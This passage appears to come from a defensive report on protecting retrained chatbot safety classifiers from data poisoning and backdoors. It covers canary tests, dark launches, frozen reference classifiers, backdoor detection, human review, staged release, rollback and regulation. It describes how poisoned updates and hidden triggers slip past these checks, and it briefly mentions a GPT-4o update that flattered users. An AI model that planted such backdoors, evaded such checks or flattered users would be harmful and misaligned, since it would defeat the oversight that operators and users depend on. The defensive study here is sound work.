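f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the classifier makes no errors on 300 examples, the developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 examples with no errors. These figures assume that the examples are a random sample of the inputs being assessed, so a perfect score on 300 old jailbreaks doesn't support the same conclusion about new ones.

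Targeted poisoning is harder to find because it affects so few inputs. The table gives the chance that a random set contains no affected input at all:

| Share of inputs affected | 300 examples | 1,000 examples | 3,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 37% | 5% | Under 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 90% | 74% | 37% |

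Even if the set contains an affected input, one extra error in 1,000 is easy to overlook. *RADE* (2026) suggests measuring the share of test examples on which two consecutive versions decide differently. The developer then has a short list of examples to inspect, though some of the changes may be corrections of earlier mistakes.

The developer can do much better by choosing examples by subject. In *Rapid Poison*, the least successful attack on a subject made the classifier flag 47% of high-school biology questions. If the canary set contains ten such questions, a classifier with that fault has only a 0.2% chance of passing them all. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) reports early evidence from several language model versions that tests aimed at particular risks reveal losses that overall scores miss. A set of 1,000 examples could cover 100 subjects with ten questions each,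 but the attacker can still choose a subject outside the set.

Backdoors are the extreme case, because the canary set is unlikely to contain the attacker's feature. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, planted backdoors in two language models that they used as classifiers for five tasks, including detecting toxic comments. The classifiers were 84% to 97% accurate on ordinary examples, so no number of canaries without the attacker's feature would have revealed the backdoors. When an input contained the feature, the classifiers gave the attacker's label at least 98.7% of the time.

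Poisoning can also weaken a classifier without changing its answers to the test examples. In *Deferred Poisoning*, He, Tian and colleagues altered the training pictures of image classifiers. One classifier kept its accuracy of 72% on clean pictures, but the smallest change to a picture that would fool it shrank by about two-thirds. The attacker in this study could alter the whole training set, which is far more than a chatbot user can do. Some of the other classifiers also lost enough accuracy for an ordinary test to show it. Still, the result is a good reason to store each known attack in several altered forms, such as reworded or translated, alongside the original.

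Small test sets also give unreliable results. Sandoval and Topcu used 300 labelled examples for each decision, and their measured detection rates had a standard error of 3 to 7 points, about as large as the five-point tolerance. Only the harmful examples count towards a detection rate, so the effective sample was smaller than 300. With a standard error of 5 points, an update that had lost 10 points of detection would pass about one time in six, and an update that had lost nothing would fail equally often. In one of Sandoval and Topcu's cases, the result changed when they used a larger test set.

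### Why the last version is a poor standard

Suppose the gate passes a new version if its detection rate on the known attacks is no more than 0.2 percentage points below the previous version's. On 1,000 attacks, that allows only two more misses per update. But if every weekly update uses the full allowance, the detection rate falls 10.4 points in a year without any version failing the gate. An attacker who shifts the boundary gradually, as described earlier, can exploit this.

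If the developer also requires every version to stay within one point of a fixed baseline, the same decline fails the test in the sixth week.

Medical regulators have a name for the gradual version of this problem, "bio-creep", from drug trials in which each new drug only has to be almost as good as the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for software that diagnoses patients. A new version had to be better on either sensitivity (the share of ill patients detected) or specificity (the share of healthy patients cleared), and no more than five points worse on the other. In one simulation, each proposed version lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating between the two. In another, the proposed versions improved for a while and then alternately declined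 and improved. The table gives the average sensitivity of the final version:

| New versions compared with | Steady decline | Improvement and decline |
|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| The last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each update with the last version worked well when many of the proposals were real improvements, but it allowed the steady decline that a patient attacker would try to cause. Comparing with the first version stopped that decline, but in the second simulation it let later versions lose about half of the improvement, because they only had to match a weak starting point. Comparing with every approved version did well in both cases. The developer of a safety classifier could get most of this benefit by comparing each update with two versions, the first and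 the best one since.

Feng and colleagues assumed that the patients stayed the same in these two simulations. When they let the ranking of the versions change over time, comparing with every approved version gave an average sensitivity of 68.7%, lower than the 71.2% from never updating. Drift could cause the same problem for a safety classifier if the developer compared versions on recent traffic alone. Fixed canaries avoid this problem, though they become less relevant as they age.

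### Trial runs on live traffic

In a trial run, which Bursztein calls a dark launch, the new version judges real requests while the old version still decides what to block. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system this way on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026.

A fixed test is not enough to predict false alarms. The older pair of classifiers and the exchange classifier were both set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but they refused 0.073% and 0.038% of live traffic, respectively.

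A targeted attack may not be visible in the total number of flags. In the invented example at the start, the classifier flagged 1,899 requests in one day. Suppose poisoning makes the new version also block all 100 daily requests about a small software library. The total rises by about 5%, which could be normal variation, and it may not rise at all if the developer resets the threshold to keep refusals constant. But a list of the requests that only the new version flags would contain all 100, and a reviewer would quickly notice that they concern the same library.

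Requests that only the old version flags deserve the same attention, since some of them may be attacks that the new version has learned to accept. There can be at most 1,899 of these a day, and they are a much better place to look for missed attacks than the traffic as a whole.

The trial can only show faults that someone's requests trigger, so an attacker with a backdoor can wait to use it until the new version replaces the old one. Attackers can also send harmless-looking traffic during the trial, so agreement between the versions is weak evidence of safety. Running both versions on stored traffic from before the suspected attack keeps attackers from influencing the test traffic, but it still misses any backdoor that the stored requests don't trigger.

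The two versions should judge the same requests at the same time. Otherwise, the developer can mistake a change in traffic for a change in the classifier. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested an alarm that compares a classifier's recent scores with its earlier ones. It detected 86.8% of the simulated changes in traffic while raising no alarm in a matched run without a change. On mixed production traffic, though, its false alarm rate was 5.4 times as high unless Leong recalibrated it on representative traffic.

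### Keeping the canaries current and secret

A canary set made in 2024 contains no jailbreaks invented since then, so a classifier can keep a perfect score on it while missing most current attacks.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available safety classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The most accurate overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The gap for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was 6.5 points.

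Young suspects that some classifiers had trained on the public prompts, which is plausible, but the two sets of prompts also differ in other ways. The public set includes 500 ordinary conversations, which are probably easy to classify, whereas only 10 of the new prompts are harmless. The new set also disguises many harmful requests as business or research tasks. Qwen3Guard's gap is far larger than the margin of error for 145 prompts, which is about eight points, so its score on the public prompts was a poor guide to its performance on the new ones.

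*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger difference for another detector, which scored perfectly on a test set that overlapped with public data and zero on 200 unseen examples. The unseen examples include direct harmful requests as well as harmless ones, so part of the difference may come from a change of task.

A private canary set can leak too. If an employee pastes a canary into the live service, it becomes deployment traffic and may end up in the next training set. The developer should remove canaries and close copies of them from the training data before each run.

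Adding new canaries from live traffic keeps the test current but also lets attackers influence it. A single wrong label can do more harm in this test than in the training data. If an attacker gets a jailbreak added with the label "harmless", every later version that correctly blocks it is marked wrong, and any version that allows it is marked right. If updates must pass every canary, that one example could stop every good update until someone finds the mistake.

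Sandoval and Topcu's experiments show another way an updated standard can fail. Their system watches traffic for unusual numbers of likely errors and repairs itself when an alarm goes off. After each successful repair, the researchers added the new kind of attack to the system's standard of normal traffic. In two of the five sequences of attacks and repairs they ran, a later kind of attack set off no alarm because the standard already included so many earlier attacks. In the longest sequence, attacks made up more than half of the "normal" traffic.

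A developer can reduce both risks by splitting the canary set into a permanent core and a dated supplement. Staff or trusted testers would write the core examples, and at least two people would check each label. Nobody would replace these examples to make a new version pass. The supplement would contain recent attacks and requests, each with its date, source and reviewer. The developer would issue a new edition of the supplement every few months and keep the old ones. *RADE* recommends a similar division between a persistent test set and a fresh one, but does not report testing whether this helps against poisoning.

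The core examples and the supplement need separate scores, because in a combined score a good result on 3,000 core examples will hide a bad one on 300 new ones. If the core score falls, the classifier now misclassifies examples it used to get right. If only the supplement score falls, the cause may be a new attack, drift or wrong labels in the supplement, and a reviewer has to find out which.

Random sampling gives an attacker little influence over the supplement. Someone who sends 3,600 of a day's million requests would contribute about one of 300 randomly chosen examples, and a reviewer would read it. Reported jailbreaks are riskier because an attacker can submit them directly. Staff can remove hidden instructions and odd formatting by writing their own examples of the same technique instead of copying the submission.

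The core set cannot stay entirely fixed, because the rules change. When Anthropic relaxed Fable 5's biology safeguards, some requests that the classifier was previously supposed to block became acceptable. Testing against a core set from before that change would have counted the improvement as a failure. Staff have to relabel the affected examples whenever the rules change, and record what they changed and why.

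### Running a frozen classifier beside the new one

A developer can also keep an older version of the classifier unchanged and run it beside the updated one, blocking a request if either flags it. Poisoning the updated version can then unblock only requests that the older version allows.

Protection against jailbreaks that appeared after the freeze depends mostly on the updated version. The combined system also doesn't prevent newly learned false alarms. If poisoning makes the updated version block every question about professional law, the combined system will block them too.

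Honest mistakes add up as well. If each classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless requests and their mistakes are independent, together they flag

0.5% + 0.5% − (0.5% × 0.5%) = 0.9975%

or about twice as many as either alone. If they make exactly the same mistakes, the total stays at 0.5%. Two versions of one classifier will probably fall in between. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of two separate classifiers were more closely correlated than those of a classifier and a probe, a very small detector that reads the main model's internal activity. Two versions of the same design are likely to overlap at least as much. This keeps down the number of false alarms, but it also means that they miss many of the same attacks.

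The developer would have to raise both thresholds to bring the total back to 0.5%, and each classifier would then catch fewer attacks. The second classifier also uses extra computing time on every request. A frozen classifier prevents the developer from deliberately relaxing the rules, so the old biology filter would have kept blocking the questions that Anthropic wanted to allow. The developer needs a way to exempt such subjects from the frozen classifier's decisions, or to replace it with a newer version after a thorough review.

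When the updated and older classifiers disagree about a request, it is better to send the request to reviewers, as in a trial run, than to block only requests that both flag. Requiring both to flag a request would prevent new false alarms, but it would also let through every harmful request that only the updated classifier detects.

The fixed older classifier has to predate the poisoning. *SpecGuard* (2026) gives an example from text generation, where some services use a small model to propose the next words and a larger one to accept or reject them. When a backdoor in the larger model takes effect, that model rejects more of a clean small model's proposals, which reveals the backdoor. When the small model had the same backdoor, the acceptance rate instead rose by 13 to 16 percentage points. A safety team that used last month's classifier as its reference could face the same problem if the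 attack began two months ago.

### Searching for backdoors before release

Since canaries can't reveal an unknown trigger, researchers have tried to find backdoors by examining the model itself. The TrojAI teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in the numbers a model has learned. Trigger inversion searches for a short piece of text or a pattern that changes the model's decision on many inputs. According to Reese and colleagues, trigger inversion was arguably more successful, especially for larger models, but it requires a lot of computation.

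In an evaluation round on large language models, the best detectors from four teams perfectly separated clean models from those with backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators then tried 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and in the worst case a detector did little better than guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors had made only a small difference to detection. The later result is worrying despite the small sample, because an attacker who can send many requests may be satisfied with a backdoor that works half the time.

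Some clean models also caused false alarms because they had learned shortcuts that behave like backdoors. The detectors that treated "ignore" as a sign of prompt injection had learned a similar shortcut. A developer would want to fix such a shortcut anyway, but could not conclude from the alarm that someone had planted it.

A developer who retrains regularly has a series of earlier versions to compare with, which the TrojAI teams did not. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that examines how fine-tuning changed a language model's weights. In one test, it flagged all 50 backdoored models, but it also flagged two of six clean models because their training had been slower than that of the clean models used to set the threshold. Adjusting for the overall size of the changes removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught all 50 backdoored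 models. However, zero false alarms among six models is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 39%, by the formula above. A team that releases an update every week would need a much better estimate.

Liu and Zou instead check individual decisions, which catches a backdoor only when someone uses it. They ask the classifier for a label and a short reason, then measure how much of the reason's wording comes from the input. A backdoored classifier often gives a reason that has little to do with the text, since the trigger determined the label. They set the threshold for this overlap using 256 clean examples, aiming to reject at most 5% of harmless inputs.

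On toxic comments, between 1.3% and 1.9% of attacks still succeeded, and the method wrongly rejected 2.5% to 3.7% of clean inputs. In the worst of the 40 combinations of model, task and attack, which involved news topics, half of the attacks succeeded. On a service with a million requests a day, a 3% false alarm rate would send about 30,000 harmless requests to reviewers, so a provider could use the check only on a small part of its traffic. The method also requires a classifier that outputs explanations for its decisions, and many safety classifiers output only a score.

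The method did much worse when the attacker had also trained the classifier to give convincing reasons. On news topics, 69% to 92% of these attacks succeeded when false alarms were limited to 10%. A check that takes more computation, asking the classifier to judge the quoted evidence and parts of the text separately, reduced this to between 46% and 63%. Liu and Zou consider that too high for automatic blocking and suggest using the check to choose cases for human review.

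## Human approval, staged release and rollback

Automatic checks miss some poisoned updates, and several of these checks pass doubtful cases to a person. People can do three jobs in a retraining loop: check the labels of individual examples, approve changes to the training data or the training process, and approve a finished version for release. A company that uses people for only one of these jobs can truthfully say that humans review its updates, but it can still miss most kinds of poisoning.

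### What each kind of approval can catch

A reviewer can catch false labels, such as a "not spam" vote on a spam email or the "harmless" label that self-training would have given a missed jailbreak. But a reviewer who correctly labels an attack message as harmful still lets it into the training set. Label review would not have stopped the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, because its emails were all correctly labeled as spam.

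In its guide *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US standards institute NIST (2025) calls poisoning with correctly labelled examples "clean-label poisoning" and considers it a realistic threat. In malware detection, for example, attackers can submit files to a shared collection while antivirus programs supply the labels. Checking labels is still worthwhile, because backdoor attacks with correct labels usually need more poisoned examples than those with false labels.

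Someone who approves changes to the data looks at the collection as a whole. A summary of the week's examples by subject, source and account might show 54 harmful examples about econometrics where there are normally one or two. NIST describes an incident at VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, in which someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family and caused the service to misclassify it. A reviewer who saw those files as a group might have asked where they came from, even though each file alone would have given little reason to object. The approver should also see changes to the process, such as a new source of data or an increase in the number of variants per submission.

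The person who approves a finished version relies on its test results. According to NIST, poisoning that does broad damage usually shows up in ordinary performance measures, but targeted poisoning is "notoriously challenging" to defend against. An approver who sees good scores on the canary set has no reason to suspect a backdoor.

### How much people can review

Suppose a developer adds 6,000 examples to the training set each week and a reviewer needs two minutes for each. Reading them all would take 200 hours, or five people working full time. If 54 of the examples are poisoned, as in *Rapid Poison*, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one is

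1 − (5,946/6,000 × 5,945/5,999 × … ), with n fractions in the product

In the last column of the table, reviewers are assumed to recognise 14% of the poisoned examples they read. Professional annotators in the earlier study missed over 86% of poisoned images, so 14% is about the best rate consistent with that study.

| Examples read | Hours a week | Chance that the sample contains poison | Chance that a reviewer recognises any |
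|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (1%) | 2 | 42% | 7% |
| 300 (5%) | 10 | 94% | 32% |
| 600 (10%) | 20 | 99.7% | 53% |
| 6,000 (all) | 200 | 100% | Over 99.9% |

The 14% may be too low for *Rapid Poison*, because a careful reader could notice that its poisoned examples were harmless texts labelled harmful. It may be too high for other attacks. The table also treats each example as a separate chance of detection, although a reviewer who misses one poisoned text will probably miss others like it.

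A reviewer who finds a wrong label also has to trace it to the submission it came from, and check everything else from that submission and account. A sample of 300 contains on average only 2.7 of the 54 poisoned examples. The model that writes variants also produces some harmless texts by accident, so a reviewer may mistake the poisoned examples for ordinary failures and correct only their labels, leaving about 51 others in the training set.

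Reading submissions before expansion takes less time than reading the variants afterwards. *Rapid Poison* had 900 submissions, which one person could read in 30 hours, and rejecting a submission removes all its variants. But a poisoned submission looks much like a genuine jailbreak, whereas a poisoned variant, such as a harmless question about contract law labelled "harmful", is easy to spot. A developer with 40 hours a week could read every submission and spend the other ten hours on a sample of the variants.

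Many developers would rather send reviewers only the items the classifier is unsure about. NIST cites a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that worked this way. Among 4,600 uncertain samples, the researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to evade the detector, mostly by simple means such as cropping or blurring. At two minutes each, analysts would need 153 hours to review all 4,600. Reviewing only uncertain items catches attacks that confuse the classifier, but analysts never see the ones it confidently gets wrong.

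### Approving out of habit

People tend to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it, which psychologists call automation bias. Label review encourages this habit. If software proposes 300 labels and 98% of them are right, a reviewer who saves time by approving them all unread still gets 294 right.

A developer can hide the proposed label until the reviewer has chosen one. This takes longer, but it prevents the reviewer from simply agreeing with the proposal. The developer can also plant examples with deliberately wrong labels and count how many the reviewer catches. By the formula used for canaries in the previous section, a reviewer who catches all 30 of 30 planted errors probably misses fewer than 10% of errors of that kind. The developer has to remove the planted examples before training.

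People who approve finished versions can defer too readily to test scores. Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that flattered users, some of its expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because the scores and the user trial looked good. The incident involved no poisoning, but the same decision would have benefited an attacker who had kept the scores high. It would help to decide in advance what approvers may do when they have a doubt that no measurement supports, such as delaying the release for two days while someone investigates.

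### Weighing delay against safety

Every check keeps the old classifier in place longer, which gives people more time to use a new jailbreak. How much they use it in that time depends on how quickly it spreads. Anthropic gives a range of one to ten days for adjusting its classifiers. Suppose people use a jailbreak ten times on the first day. If use stays at that level, they will have used it ten times before a one-day fix and 100 times before a ten-day fix. If use doubles every day, they will have used it 10,230 times before the ten-day fix.

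In Piet and colleagues' tests, monthly retraining worked as well as weekly, so the jailbreaks people shared in 2023 probably changed slowly enough for a developer to spend several days on review. The tests are weaker evidence about how fast a single jailbreak reaches new users, because the researchers simulated most of the jailbreaks.

A two-speed design lets some fixes go out without waiting for a full review. When a jailbreak appears, staff write a narrow rule against it, such as one that blocks any request containing a distinctive passage from the published prompt. The rule runs separately from the classifier and doesn't change it. It expires after, say, two weeks unless a named person renews it. Meanwhile the developer collects and reviews examples, then retrains the classifier at the slower pace.

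An attacker can still abuse the fast part by submitting a jailbreak padded with a competitor's name, hoping that hurried staff will write a rule that blocks the name. But people can read a rule and see what it blocks, which they can't do with a neural network's weights, and the damage ends when the rule expires.

Narrow rules are easy to evade by rewording, and broad ones block innocent users. Rules also accumulate unless they expire. Suppose staff add ten a week and each blocks 20 harmless requests a day. If rules expire after two weeks, 20 are active at any time and block 400 harmless requests a day, on top of the 999 that the classifier blocks in the invented example. If rules never expired, there would be 520 after a year, blocking 10,400 harmless requests a day. However, a jailbreak works again if its rule expires before the retrained classifier is ready.

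Developers who use self-training also have to keep the rules' decisions out of the training labels. Otherwise the classifier will learn to block whatever a mistaken rule blocked, and an error that would have lasted two weeks will become permanent.

For attacks that no rule can describe, Bursztein recommends having controls ready to delay or halt processing while staff debug the classifier, and knowing in advance whom to call. An AI company might stop answering questions on one dangerous subject for a few hours. This would block legitimate questions too, but it doesn't require training anything in a hurry.

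### Releasing a version in stages

In a staged release, the new version first makes real decisions for a small part of the traffic. Bursztein lists this as an alternative to the dark launch described in the previous section. A developer could start with 1% of accounts, move to 10% after a few days and then to everyone, and stop if something looks wrong.

Broad faults show up quickly. On the invented day, the classifier flags 1,899 of a million requests, so 1% of the traffic should produce about 19 flags. If the new version wrongly blocks twice as many harmless requests, it will produce about 29. That difference could be chance on one day, but over a week the difference between 133 and 203 flags would be hard to miss.

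A staged release is slow to reveal narrow faults. If poisoning blocks all 100 daily requests about a small software library, a release to 1% of traffic will block only about one of them a day. If one blocked user in 100 appeals, the developer will wait about 100 days for a complaint. A dark launch is much better at finding this fault because it compares both versions on all the traffic. A staged release also shows how people react, and it limits the harm from faults the dark launch missed.

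Staged release also limits what attackers can do. If the first stage covers 1% of accounts, someone with 1,000 accounts would have about ten in it, and only those ten could use a backdoor in the new classifier. But that person could also learn what has changed by comparing the answers those ten accounts get with the answers the others get. A shorter first stage reduces that advantage but gives staff less time to notice a fault.

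### Why restoring an old version is not enough

A developer who finds a poisoned classifier can restore an earlier version within minutes, provided someone kept it, but this doesn't remove the poison from the training data. Suppose a classifier retrains every week, poison entered the data used for version 10, and staff notice a fault in version 14. They restore version 9 and the fault disappears. The next week, the scheduled job trains version 15 on everything in the data store, including the poison, and the fault comes back.

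Staff have to stop the scheduled retraining job and clean the stored training data before they retrain. Cleaning the data requires records made when it arrived. For every example, the developer needs the account it came from, the date, the label and who or what supplied the label. A synthetic example also needs a link to the submission it came from. For every version of the classifier, the developer needs an exact copy or list of the training data, the code and settings, the threshold, the earlier version it started from and the name of the person who approved it.

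Staff can also use these records to work back from an attack. NIST describes poison forensics, a technique that traces a successful attack on the running classifier to the training examples responsible. Finding one of those examples may lead staff to the account that submitted it, and then to that account's other submissions.

The poison may also have left traces elsewhere. If versions 10 to 13 labelled new traffic, some of their labels are wrong even though the messages came from honest users, so someone has to discard or recheck those labels. If each version was trained from the previous one, the effect remains in the weights even after the poisoned data are removed, and the developer has to restart training from version 9. The dated supplement to the canary set also needs checking.

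Restoring version 9 also removes what later versions learned about genuine jailbreaks. Temporary rules can cover the best-known ones until a clean version is ready.

The hardest part is finding all the poison. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) manipulated 1% of the training data for image classifiers, then deleted the part that a developer might have identified and retrained from scratch. The effect remained even when they deleted 80% of the manipulated pictures. In a collection of 50,000 pictures, that would leave 100 of the 500 manipulated ones. The fault that returned with version 15 in the example could therefore return again after a cleanup that staff considered thorough.

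If staff know roughly when the attack began but not which messages belong to it, they can delete all the traffic collected since then. This removes more of the poisoned data but also discards several weeks of clean examples. It is worthwhile when staff can write replacements for those examples.

### Removing the influence of data without retraining

Machine unlearning means trying to remove the effect of particular training examples from a trained model. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that the term should apply only when the result is nearly indistinguishable from a model retrained without those examples. By that standard, teaching a classifier to give the right answer on known poisoned messages is not unlearning, because the backdoor may still work on new ones.

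Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a small language model that they trained to judge whether film reviews were positive. The conditions were generous, since each method received a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to a tenth of the computing time of the original training. None consistently matched retraining from scratch.

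The results depended on the attack. In one test, 1,250 poisoned pictures reduced the image classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Continuing to train it on the clean pictures raised this to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% of a retrained model. But the same method usually failed against targeted poisoning, even when overall accuracy looked good, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

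Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on simpler models. Poisoned examples move a model further than ordinary ones do, so undoing their effect takes more training than the time limit allowed. Poisoned examples also move the model in a direction that clean examples hardly affect, so more training on clean data does little to reverse the shift.

Some methods can work when only some of the poisoned examples are known. Selective Synaptic Dampening weakens the weights that matter much more for the known poisoned examples than for the rest of the data. In Goel and colleagues' tests, it removed a backdoor triggered by a small white patch when only 10% of the poisoned pictures were known, but it significantly reduced overall accuracy. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) report a version that reduces the average accuracy loss from 5.68% to 1.41%.

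However, the original method failed completely when labels were swapped between two classes, such as cats and dogs. False reports that swap "harmful" and "harmless" look more like this case than like the white patch.

*Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to correct a model's weights using a small set of examples that resemble the suspected poison. The method nearly eliminated backdoors without the original training data. That would help a developer with poor records, but the developer still has to know what kind of poison to imitate.

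The usual reason for avoiding retraining is that it is slow, but this matters less for a safety classifier than for a large chatbot. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* reports that removing about 1,000 poisoned examples from a summarisation model takes 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics processor. Anthropic takes the same time to create a new classifier in a quick update. The models and hardware differ, so the times aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a developer with a small classifier should normally clean the data and retrain. Unlearning might serve as a stopgap while staff look for the remaining poisoned data.

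Partitioned voting, described earlier, allows another form of rollback. If *Rapid Poison*'s 18 submissions had reached 15 of 51 classifiers, the developer could retrain those 15 without them and keep the other 36. As long as staff had found all 18, the result would be the same as if the submissions had never arrived.

### Access inside the company

In the earlier calculation, an outsider had to send 3,600 messages to get 54 poisoned examples into the training set, but an employee who can edit the data could add those 54 directly.

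NIST recommends ordinary security measures, including access controls and ways to verify where a dataset came from and that nobody has altered it. The person who adds data shouldn't be able to approve it, and neither that person nor the approver should be able to release a version alone. When someone approves a training set, software can compute its hash, a value that changes if even one character of the data does. The training job then rejects any data with a different hash. Otherwise, an insider could edit the file after it was approved.

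The same separation should cover the threshold, the canary set and the instructions for the model that writes variants, because someone who controls any one of these may not need to control the data. An insider who can relabel canaries can make a poisoned version pass. Append-only logs help establish who changed what.

A two-person rule fails if the two people collude, if an attacker steals both their accounts, or if the second person approves everything out of habit. NIST considers attackers who control the training code or settings an even harder problem, because the randomness in machine learning makes it difficult to verify that a training program did only what it should.

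### Official rules

Under Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The self-trained classifier that keeps blocking farmers' questions about fertiliser has this kind of feedback loop. The article also requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning.

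These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

The high-risk uses include employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A general chatbot's safety classifier is not among them, so Article 15 would not normally apply to it. The article could apply if the classifier were part of a high-risk system, such as an assistant that helps choose job applicants.

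The US Food and Drug Administration has a more detailed procedure, but only for medical devices. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, explains how a manufacturer can get future updates approved in advance. The manufacturer describes the planned changes, explains how it will manage data and retrain, test and release each update, and assesses the risks. It can then make those changes without a new application, whether people or software carry them out. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

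The guidance is nonbinding, although a 2022 US law provides the basis for such plans. The guidance defines test data much like a canary set, as data that are never used to train the algorithm and should generally come from different sites than the training data. The law also guards against the gradual decline discussed in the previous section. A manufacturer that seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with an older one that had such a plan must use the version of the older device from before the planned updates.

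An AI company could borrow this procedure for a chatbot's safety classifier, although none of it applies to such a classifier unless it belongs to a medical device. The company would state in advance which changes software may release without human approval, and a person would review all others. For instance, software might be allowed to add new examples of a known jailbreak if the false positive rate stays within half a percentage point of the baseline. An attacker could aim for changes that stay within the limits, so the company would have to keep the limits narrow.

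NIST's guide covers poisoning of classifiers in general, including ones that learn from live data, so its advice is relevant to a chatbot's safety classifier. However, NIST describes the guidance as voluntary.
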